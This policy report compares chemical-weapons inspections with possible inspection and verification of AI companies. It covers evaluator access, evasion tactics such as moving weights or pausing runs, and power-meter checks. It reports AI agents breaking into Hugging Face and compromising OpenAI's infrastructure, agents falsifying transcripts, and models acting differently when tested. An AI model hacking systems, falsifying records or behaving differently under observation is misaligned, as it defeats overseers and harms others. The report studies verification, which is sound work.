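**Documents.** Paragraph 47 lets inspectors examine the documents and records that *they* consider relevant. This is a strong right at Schedule 2 sites. At Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, a more specific rule takes precedence and requires both sides to agree on access to records. These sites account for about 70% of the OPCW's industrial inspections, and access to records there depends on the company's cooperation.

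Under paragraph 46, inspectors may interview any member of staff, but a representative of the host government must be present. The representative may object that a question is irrelevant. If the team leader insists that it is relevant, the question goes to the host government in writing. The inspectors may note a refusal, and the host government's explanation for it, in the part of their report that deals with cooperation. A written question is much less useful than asking a shift supervisor in person, because it gives the company time to compose an answer.

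The escort's presence also makes it hard for an employee to contradict the briefing. The employee would be accusing the employer in front of a government official and possibly a manager, since paragraph 46 doesn't bar company staff from the room. Interviews are therefore good for finding honest inconsistencies, such as a laboratory technician describing a night shift that the site manager didn't mention, but poor at getting employees to reveal what they know is secret.

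Insiders can add a lot to what inspectors know once they are free to talk, as happened in Syria. In August 2025, after the fall of the Assad government, former chemical weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security concerns delayed the OPCW's team until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them, and they opened an investigation. This was a military site under a new government that was otherwise cooperating, so the case is weak evidence about chemical companies. Still, even a good tip is of limited use when the evidence is easy to move and inspectors arrive five months later.

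**Clarification.** Paragraph 51 obliges the host to clear up ambiguities during the inspection. Inspectors would use this right to clarification more than any other to question a briefing, because any mismatch between the slides and the site is an ambiguity. They must ask promptly, so a team that notices something odd on the first afternoon shouldn't save it for the final meeting. If the host can't explain a building or object, any photographs of it go into the inspection report with the open question.

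Under paragraph 48 the host's people take the photographs, as the Soviet hosts insisted on doing in 1991. Unlike the 1991 visitors, the inspectors decide whether a photograph shows what they asked for, and the host must retake it if it doesn't. The Australian office wrote in its guide that no OPCW team had yet asked for a photograph in Australia.

Under paragraph 40, inspectors can ask staff to carry out an operation, and UKNA gives sampling and stock-taking as examples they may want to watch. Inspectors can use this right to test a company's explanation. If the company blames a faulty level gauge for two missing tonnes, they can ask to watch staff measure the tank by another method. If it says a reactor has been out of use for years, they can ask staff to open it. The company will often have a good reason to refuse in the middle of a production run.

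### The arithmetic of choosing buildings

A team with a day or two can't visit every building on a large site, so its chance of finding something depends on how it chooses which ones to visit. Suppose a site has 20 similar buildings, the team has time for 8, and one building hides something that an inspector would recognise on entering. If the team chooses at random, it has a 40% chance of finding it.

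Suppose the host fills five of the eight visits with buildings it knows are clean. It might do this through the tour, the suggested order of visits or a long demonstration in the newest plant. That leaves three visits for the other 15 buildings, so the team's chance of finding anything falls from 40% to 20%, although its report still lists eight buildings visited.

The general formula for a random choice is

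P = 1 − C(N − h, n) / C(N, n)

where N is the number of buildings, h the number that hide something, n the number of visits, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible choices that miss every hidden building. When the host fills k visits with clean buildings, N becomes N − k and n becomes n − k.

| | 1 hidden building | 2 hidden buildings |
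|---|---|---|
| 8 random visits among 20 buildings | 40% | 65% |
| 5 visits filled by the host, 3 random visits among the other 15 | 20% | 37% |

For two hidden buildings, the first figure is 1 − (12 × 11)/(20 × 19) and the second is 1 − (12 × 11)/(15 × 14).

The inspection has to focus on the declared plants, and Jordi Chemicals has five that make organic chemicals, so the host can fill those five visits without deceiving the inspectors. The company knows before the team arrives that inspectors will go to these plants, so it would hide nothing there.

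Inspectors don't choose buildings at random, and they are usually right not to, because most buildings on a chemical site could not hold a secret production line and a trained chemist can see this from outside. If the tour lets the team rule out 8 of the 20 buildings, such as the canteen and the open sheds, then eight visits among the remaining 12 find the hidden building 67% of the time. Even if the host fills five of the visits with clean buildings from those 12, the other three visits are spread among the seven buildings left, and the chance is 43%. Eight random visits among all 20 buildings would find it 40% of the time, so a good look round the site can more than make up for a steered plan.

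But the company can read the same guidance as the inspectors, so it knows that teams favour multipurpose batch plants and corrosion-resistant reactors and rarely spend long in furniture stores. If it hides the work in one of the eight buildings that the team always rules out, the team will never find it, however many times it visits.

A team that can visit eight of a plant's 20 buildings could choose six by judgement and draw the other two by lot from the remaining 14. Wherever the company hid its work, the team would have at least a 14% chance of finding it, and a much better chance if the work was somewhere that looked suspicious. The draw would have to take place after the briefing, and the visits soon after the draw, or the company could empty the building first. Neither the treaty's general rules nor the national guides suggest drawing lots as a routine method. The closest method is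 random selective access, the managed-access measure under which the host limits how many buildings the team enters in order to protect the company's secrets.

These figures are correct only if inspectors recognise the hidden work when they enter the building. A team that accepts a false explanation for what it sees there will miss the work. If the chance of being deceived is one in two, the 40% falls to 20% and the 20% to 10%.

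### How the OPCW grades discrepancies

The table sets side by side the three grades that the OPCW gives to differences between a declaration and a site.

| Grade | Typical finding | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Gather further information | Wrong owner, address, number of plants, product codes or production range | The company corrects the next declaration |
| Issue requiring further attention | An undeclared plant or activity, or production figures that are badly wrong | The company and the government correct the declaration and send it again |
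| Uncertainty | Records too poor for a mass balance, or too little access to verify that there are no Schedule 1 chemicals | The Director-General asks the government for clarification and, if doubts remain, informs the Executive Council |

Choosing between the two milder grades is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose a company declares three organic plants and the inspectors count four. This could be a wrong number of plants, which UKNA treats as minor and common, or a failure to declare a plant, which is serious. An OCPF declaration gives only an approximate number of plants, which favours the milder reading. The product of the fourth plant presumably determines the grade.

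An uncertainty records that the inspectors could not determine something. A company can receive one even if its only mistake was losing paperwork.

The company doesn't see the grades in writing when the team leaves, because the preliminary findings list every open matter as a pending issue. The OPCW decides the grades while preparing the final report in The Hague, after the team leader has discussed the findings with a supervisor. Company staff and escorts review the draft preliminary findings and can propose changes, and the government can comment on the final report. Inspectors who disagree with their colleagues can have their own observations attached as an annex.

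The form compares what the government declared with what the team verified. It has no column for what the company said in the briefing and no grade for a false statement there. If a company's declaration is accurate but its presenter misleads the team about the use of a laboratory, the tables would still show full agreement, though the inspectors could mention the misleading statement under the host's cooperation or as an unresolved ambiguity.

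### The latest inspection figures

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to the Director-General's statement of March 2026. They covered 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 OCPF sites. The total was the same as in 2024, with seven more inspections at Schedule 2 sites and seven fewer at OCPF sites. The OPCW carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries between 1997 and the end of August 2025.

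The OPCW plans 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. By the time of the statement it had completed about 45 of the 210, roughly on schedule, but the Director-General warned that security conditions, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing the full plan.

The statement gives no figures for discrepancies, uncertainties or sampling missions in 2025. UKNA says only that uncertainties are very rare and that relatively few issues require further attention. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero says that one of the three inspections at British OCPF sites in 2025 included sampling.

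Low numbers are good evidence that declarations are mostly accurate at the sites inspectors visit, because the team compares the declaration with the site's records and evidently finds mostly small errors. They also suggest that hosts rarely refuse enough access or lose enough records to produce an uncertainty. They are weaker evidence about the other declared sites, since the OPCW inspects only a selection each year and some sites fall below the inspection threshold. Low numbers may also reflect deterrence, since a company that expects inspectors has a reason to keep prohibited work elsewhere.

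Inspections without a serious finding are much weaker evidence that nobody is hiding anything. Suppose that 5 of the 200 inspected sites had each hidden one building. Under the odds worked out above, inspectors who chose at random would miss all five about 8% of the time (0.6 multiplied by itself five times). Inspectors whose hosts had filled five of their eight visits would miss all five about 33% of the time, so a year without a serious finding would not be surprising. Nobody knows the true odds, and the figure of five sites is invented, but the comparison shows that the same record is weaker evidence when the hosts have more influence over the plan.

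The OPCW verified in January 2016 that all the chemical weapons Syria had declared were destroyed, but it was never able to verify that the declaration was complete. It now says that the former authorities continually tried to mislead it, without success. By March 2026, 19 of the 26 problems it had identified in the declarations were still unresolved, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. The doubts came partly from evidence that Syrian forces were still using chemical weapons after the government had supposedly given them up, and a chemical company that hid a few kilograms would leave no evidence of that kind.

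## How an AI company's briefing could steer inspectors

No international body inspects AI companies, though more people are asking for one. In October 2026, 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter calling for international oversight of advanced AI models, according to a Russian news report, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the letter, wants an authority modelled on drug regulation, to which companies would submit evidence before releasing a model. Libnanews' *AI* (November 2026) stresses that this is a researcher's proposal and that no such body exists. At the United Nations in September, more than 30 countries backed a declaration that left open whether the world needs a new AI institution, as Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports.

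Few of these proposals are modelled on the CWC. Regroup Playbook favours the UN's aviation agency as a model and says that policymakers have most often looked to nuclear weapons control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) does include the OPCW among the bodies it studies for lessons about AI. The CWC is a natural comparison because it sends inspectors into ordinary companies whose equipment has mostly harmless uses.

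Suppose governments agreed to inspect AI companies and copied the OPCW's routine of five days' notice, a briefing of up to three hours, an agreed plan and 24 hours of inspection.

### What the briefing would cover

The inspected party would be an AI operator, meaning a company that trains or runs advanced AI models, or the data centre that hosts them. Its main equipment is accelerators, the specialised chips that do the computing. Its main products are models, which are large files of numbers called weights. A training run, the computation that produces a model, can last for months, and the company saves intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints.

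Jordi AI, a fictional company, uses 100,000 accelerators. It has 30,000 in its own building and rents 50,000 from a cloud company in the hall next door and 20,000 abroad. A useful briefing would cover at least the following.

| Part of the briefing | What inspectors would need to hear | Nearest equivalent at a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and tenants | Every building where the company's models run, who owns it and who else rents space there | Site plan, including other firms inside the fence |
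| Accelerators | Number and type in each hall, and whose work they are doing | Reactors and their capacity |
| Training runs in progress | Start date, accelerators used, purpose and expected end | Production units |
| Models held | Every model and saved version, including those that only staff use | List of chemicals on site |
| Tests | Which safety tests staff ran, on which versions, with what results | Laboratory results |
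| Security rules | Rooms, devices and files that are off limits, and why | Safety rules |
| Staff to interview | Who runs training, who monitors the models and who maintains the logs | Names and functions of plant staff |

A tour would do little to fill gaps in the company's briefing. Unlike at a chemical plant, inspectors would have no pipes to follow, and a hall of accelerators training a dangerous model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

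### The access that companies grant today

Outside assessors already work inside AI companies on terms they negotiate with those companies. They have no treaty or right of entry to rely on, so their position is weaker than an OPCW team's. Their reports are still the best available evidence of how a company would handle inspectors.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigate, on terms described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI invited them for two days, then twice more, for six days on site in total. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that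 the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of single agents' work, including the agents' raw written reasoning.

METR also spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, another leading AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with staff.

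On 12 September, while that study was under way, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest need Anthropic's permission to publish.

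OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers. The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but argues that it does not meet the promise.

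| Assessment | Length | What the company provides | What the assessors may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | Six days on site | Messages and transcripts from dates that OpenAI set | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, August–October 2026 | About 11 weeks | Internal data, a private risk report, staff interviews | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
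| METR embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Continuing | Tools close to those of the company's own risk assessors | Anthropic may ask for removals in narrow categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI may request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing on internal-only models |

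### Which company, which building, which dates

The CWC uses operational control to define a plant site, but two companies could fairly claim that control at a rented data centre. The cloud company controls the building, the power and the chips, while the tenant controls what the chips compute. If the agreement made the cloud company the inspected party, its staff could give inspectors a complete and honest tour without knowing what the tenant is training.

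If the tenant were the inspected party, Jordi AI could declare only its own building, and inspectors would see 30% of its accelerators. Another government would declare the 20,000 accelerators abroad, and a different team might visit them in a different year. Jordi AI could keep a sensitive training run out of sight without lying, by scheduling it in the rented hall.

AI companies today set limits more by subject and date than by building. OpenAI limited the Hugging Face investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, its internal investigation and its planned remedies. Some limit was sensible for a visit that OpenAI first planned to last two days. But these limits meant that the three researchers could describe what the agents did without being able to judge whether OpenAI had missed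 earlier warnings or was now fixing the right things.

METR's new alignment assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, the company's largest so far using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR sets its own priorities within that run. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

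### Which models and versions

Inspectors who see a drum of a chemical company's product have seen what it sells, but an AI company's released model is only one version among many, and possibly the best-behaved one. Until recently, outside testers often saw only that version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before it releases them.

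Suppose Jordi AI saves a checkpoint on each day of a 90-day training run. A dangerous tendency appears in 30 checkpoints from the middle of the run, and later training hides it. If inspectors have time to test five checkpoints and draw them by lot, they have about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 30. If the company offers them the last five, the chance is zero. The company could easily defend its choice, because the last checkpoints are the ones customers will use.

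In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But an outsider who hasn't seen a list of all of a company's models has to trust the company about which ones are most capable. Transluce will see at least one internal-only model at OpenAI and may not publish results about it.

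### Which tests

An AI company's safety tests serve the same purpose as production records at a chemical plant, except that the company also designs the tests. It can highlight the tests its models pass, describe a failure as a flaw in the test, or not mention that it never ran a particular test.

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 worked much like a briefing, and METR had an unusual chance to compare it with other evidence. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in mid-July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of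 acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Nothing in this suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and the company provided the material that made the criticism possible. A team with only the public report would have had little basis for the same conclusion.

Transluce's assignment at OpenAI directly addresses this kind of steering, because its staff will review how well OpenAI's tests capture deception and similar behaviour. They will see only "select" tests and can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce says it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. The OPCW's report form has no place for this information.

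Even an honest presentation of complete results can mislead inspectors. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or overseen. A presenter who reports good results in good faith may therefore not know how the model behaves at other times, like a site manager who doesn't know the plant runs a night shift.

### Time spent on slides

Even if the 24 hours started only after the briefing, as at a chemical plant, inspectors at an AI company would have far more material than they could read in a day. The three researchers at OpenAI had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. If each had read for ten hours a day for six days, they would have had about eight minutes per transcript. They handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

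OpenAI invited them back in early August to answer their questions about how it had put the datasets together, and again in mid-August to give them a more complete set of transcripts. Until that last visit, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that ran through the agents' messages, was a stage of a project, when it was the name of an agent. An OPCW team whose host refused to extend its inspection would have left without correcting such a mistake.

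A company that wanted to waste the inspectors' time could do it without long speeches, by delivering everything they asked for, unsorted, on the first morning. The inspectors would then depend on whoever offered to show them the relevant parts.

### Secrecy as a reason to refuse

AI companies have strong reasons for secrecy. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, and a rival could learn a lot from one page about a training method. Inspectors under an international agreement would include citizens of competing countries.

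OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", Mother Jones reports. These grounds are broad enough to cover most of what an assessor might want. The CWC's rules on managed access are stricter, because a host that limits access must try to show compliance in another way. Apollo has a partial substitute for that requirement in its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

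Anthropic withheld evidence in METR's study from the public, not from the assessors: METR saw the evidence, and Anthropic then removed most of what METR had found most informative from the published version. METR could disclose that this had happened, and it published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map and make the risks worse.

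That is a serious argument, but it would apply only in part to an international inspectorate. An AI inspectorate that kept its reports confidential, as the OPCW does, could read the sensitive evidence without publishing it. Getting the company to let inspectors read it would be harder. A host could use McCandlish's reasoning there too, and say that inspectors from a rival country might take the road map home.

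OpenAI's limits on quotation were smaller but still affected the evidence. The researchers' private report on the Hugging Face attack contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, and the researchers paraphrased others.

### Who speaks, and who explains the logs

Apollo's assessors at OpenAI have less freedom to talk to staff than OPCW inspectors do. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts them, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

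Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the staff messaging system. Slack would be the AI company's equivalent of the log sheet beside the reactor, because people write in both for their colleagues, without inspectors in mind. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

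Inspectors need more help reading an AI company's logs than a chemical plant's batch sheets. A chemist from any country can read "31 tonnes" on a production record, but an outsider reading the logs has to learn from the company's own engineers what each field means, which systems write to the logs, and what the company filtered out before handing them over. The investigators' second visit to OpenAI was partly about this problem, and they could resolve it because staff answered their questions during a busy period. Staff who wished to mislead them could have misdescribed a filter without altering the data.

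Assessors may also soften their own wording so that companies will invite them back. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, has closer ties to its host. Anthropic will pay for its work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Inspectors with a treaty right of entry and their own budget would have less reason to please the host.

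### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has gone furthest towards a legal right to check. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for weaknesses, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from a provider. If these are insufficient, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts to help, and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means.

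The Act also lets the Commission hold something close to a briefing, a "structured dialogue" in which the company explains its internal testing and safeguards before the Commission asks for access. A company that then answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The penalty for incomplete information matters most here, because steering usually works by leaving things out.

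Articles 91 and 92 do not provide for officials to visit a company's premises. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The Commission also has to know what to ask for, and it learns this largely from documents the company wrote.

### How an AI site differs from a chemical plant

Before a visit, an AI company can move its most sensitive product off the site, which a chemical company can't do with its reactors. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Staff could copy the model to a server in another country, delete the original, and truthfully tell inspectors that it is not on the site.

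Accelerators are much harder to move, but a company can change what they are running. Jordi AI could pause a forbidden run the day before the visit and resume it afterwards. If accelerators rent for $2 an hour, leaving all 50,000 in the rented hall idle for five days would cost $12 million, a small sum compared with a leading AI company's budget. Jordi AI could lose even less by giving them ordinary work that week.

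The second difference is that nobody has agreed what inspectors would look for. AI has no equivalent of the CWC's schedules. Regroup Playbook notes that firms hoping to audit AI models want a globally recognised benchmark, and that none exists. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But this threshold triggers duties, not a ban, and it measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do.

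Without an agreed list, inspectors would have to rely on the company's own terms. Jordi AI could tell them that it has no "dangerous" models and no "frontier" training in progress, and both claims would depend on its definitions. METR and Anthropic disagreed over the early-warning threshold even though it was written down and both had the same evidence, which shows how much room such terms leave for interpretation. An international agreement would have to define them before the first visit, or the host would define them in its own favour at each briefing.

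### The case that AI sites are easier to check

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that can be verified and independently audited. The main support for this view is that computers log what they do automatically and in detail, whereas a plant operator who makes an illegal batch can leave it out of the records. Inspectors with a searchable archive of these logs could cover the whole year instead of a couple of sampled months.

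The Hugging Face investigation partly supports this. Three people reconstructed, almost hour by hour, what some 1,200 agents had said to one another over several days. No OPCW team could do that for the conversations in a control room. Inspectors who doubt a claim about a model can also give it the same task a hundred times, but they can't rerun a past month of a chemical plant's operations.

This works only if inspectors can search the records themselves. If company staff run the search and hand over the results, the inspectors are back to checking a database that the host chose. The logs may also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues say that their datasets were missing a small fraction of the relevant activity, and they found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Inspectors at a chemical plant have to worry about false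 records that people write, but at an AI company the models under inspection may also be able to alter the records without the knowledge of the staff who present them.

Stationing inspectors permanently at the company might solve more of these problems than better logs would. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. If a team works in the building for months, the company has no notice period in which to move a model or pause a run, and the team can compare what staff said in the first week with what they do in the tenth. The OPCW could never afford this at thousands of chemical sites, but only a few companies train the most advanced AI models.

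## What verifiers of an AI site could check without the company's word

Even evaluators who work inside an AI company for months mostly read records that the company's own systems produced. Verifiers, the people who check compliance for the other parties to an agreement, would also want evidence that the company didn't produce. Researchers have designed many ways to get such evidence since 2023 but have tried few of them outside a laboratory.

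*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes an early scheme in which software built into each accelerator would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in its memory. The company would keep enough information about each training run to show inspectors how it had produced those weights. Governments would track accelerators from the factory so that nobody could collect thousands of them unnoticed.

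*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, protected reporting by staff, interviews, and national intelligence. Verifiers would use them to check the company's claims about its declared computing and to find undeclared computing. Baker and colleagues think a cheat could probably evade the chip features, traffic readers and sensors until researchers have made substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, also describes the available mechanisms as varying in maturity.

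| Claim in the briefing | Check | What it needs | Trials so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the site | Satellite images, grid data | Nothing from the company | Satellites have a long record in arms control |
| Number and type of accelerators | Delivery records, serial numbers, location signals | Access to the halls; software on the chips | Nvidia's location tool covers over 100,000 chips |
| Amount of computing | Power meters | Access to the power feed; simple meters | Measurements on single chips |
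| No undeclared training | Analysis of power or current | Fast meters, or a probe on each chip watched | Simulated sites; real single chips |
| Traffic between chips | Network taps | New devices; perhaps redesigned hardware | Mostly designs |
| How a model was trained | Signed logs, fingerprints, re-running | The company's data and code; trusted computers | Small research systems |
| Which model answers customers | Cryptographic proof | Special software and a lot of computing | A working prototype |
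| What staff know | Interviews, protected reporting | Private access to staff | Long practice in other fields |

### The size of the site

Verifiers can study satellite images of a data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and generators, and infrared images of its heat, without telling the company. They can also use the size of its grid connection to roughly estimate the most accelerators it could run, because a site that can draw only 40 MW can't run 100,000 accelerators at 1 kW each. They would probably need the host country's help to learn the size of the connection, and they would have to add any power the site generates itself.

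None of this shows who owns the machines inside or what they compute. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a state could hide a data centre underground or underwater, or spread the work over many small sites. Hiding also carries risks. For example, few firms have built underwater data centres, so hiring one would give outsiders a chance to report the project.

Hidden rooms are easier to rule out during construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, checks a facility's design while it is being built. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. Such checks need the company's cooperation and come too late for existing buildings.

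### The number and type of accelerators

Verifiers could check a company's stated number of accelerators with its suppliers, who know how many they delivered. Baker and colleagues propose checking random samples of chips against a record of their owners and locations from manufacture to destruction. Older chips would be harder to check because verifiers would have to trace many of them retroactively.

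Part of such a system already exists for American export controls. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced accelerators, has a tool called Fleet Intelligence that reports chips' identity and location. It covers more than 100,000 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install the tool, and it plans physical checks after delivery. It hasn't said what happens to customers who don't comply. A Chinese inspector would also have little reason to rely on a location report from an American manufacturer.

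*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends checking chips' locations with "pings". A server at a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near. CSET concludes that this method is affordable but has significant shortcomings. It recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results and a trusted third party to run the servers.

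A ping can't distinguish a company's own hall from the rented one next door. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within one millisecond only places the chip within about 100 km. Inspectors therefore still have to walk through the halls, count the racks and read serial numbers. At eight accelerators per server, 16,000 accelerators fill 2,000 servers. If one server in ten held a different type of accelerator from the one declared, inspectors who opened 50 servers chosen at random would almost certainly find at least one of them.

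### A power reading that is too high

Every operation uses energy, so verifiers can use a meter on the power feed to estimate the most computing a site could have done. They can own the meter and leave it in place all year. If a company paused a forbidden run during an inspection, the readings would show a drop in power unless the company gave the accelerators other work.

Suppose Jordi AI opens another data centre and declares 16,000 accelerators, while the meter shows an average of 34 MW over a week. To check the declaration, the verifiers need an estimate of the power each accelerator draws. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models a single accelerator board with a peak of 850 W and a fixed overhead of 250 W, or 1.1 kW in total. At that rate the site should draw 17.6 MW. The other 16.4 MW could power about 14,900 more accelerators, nearly as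 many as the company declared.

But 1.1 kW is an illustrative figure for one board, and a real site must also power processors, network equipment and cooling. Jordi AI says its accelerators use 1.4 kW each with all equipment included. The table shows how much depends on this number.

| Power per accelerator | Expected for 16,000 | Unexplained, out of 34 MW | Extra accelerators it could feed |
|---|---|---|---|
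| 1.1 kW, the researchers' illustrative figure | 17.6 MW | 16.4 MW | 14,900 |
| 1.4 kW, the company's assumed figure | 22.4 MW | 11.6 MW | 8,300 |
| 2.125 kW | 34 MW | 0 | 0 |

The company could explain the whole discrepancy by claiming a little over 2.1 kW per accelerator, so the inspectors should measure the power themselves. They can choose a rack at random, ask staff to run it at full load, and read its power with their own meter. If a rack of 32 accelerators draws 40 kW, each uses 1.25 kW, or 1.4 kW with cooling that adds 12%. Measuring at full load favors the company, since its accelerators will usually draw less.

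Even with 1.4 kW confirmed, 11.6 MW has several possible innocent explanations.

| Explanation | Check that separates it from hidden accelerators |
|---|---|
| Another tenant's machines, or ordinary servers, share the feed | Meter each hall separately, then visit the halls that draw the excess |
| Cooling uses more than the company thought | Meter the chillers and compare hot days with cool ones |
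| The accelerators are a more power-hungry type | Open servers drawn by lot and check serial numbers with the maker |
| Batteries were charging | Look at several weeks; the site should draw less when they discharge |
| Engineers were testing a new hall with electric heaters | Visit the hall; the draw should be steady and end with the test |
| The meter is faulty or wrongly scaled | Install a second meter and compare it with the grid company's |

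Several of these may be true at once. Suppose the separate meters show that a bank's servers use 5 MW and that the chillers use 3 MW more than Jordi AI allowed for. This leaves 3.6 MW unexplained, enough to run about 2,600 accelerators. The inspectors can still use the hall meters to see which cable carries the excess, and so which doors to ask to have opened.

### A power reading that looks normal

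A power reading that matches the declaration is weaker evidence than one that doesn't. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much extra work a company could run on its declared machines without the meter showing it. This is possible because operations use different amounts of energy. On an Nvidia A100, an accelerator from 2020, the arithmetic they measured used between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules per operation. Even within one number format, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. A company can do its declared work with less energy than the verifiers assume and use the difference for hidden work.

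Their limit on hidden work, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

β(h) = min[ s·h + b, (1 − h)·γ ]

Here h is the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The first term is the energy limit, where s reflects uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses and b reflects uncertainty about idle power. The second term is the time limit, because hidden work can run only when the machine is otherwise free, and γ is how much faster hidden work can run than declared work. The A100 measurements imply s ≈ 2.14 and b ≈ 0.26, and γ is 2 when the hidden work uses a simpler number format. The two limits meet at h = 0.42, where β is 1.16, so a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared format.

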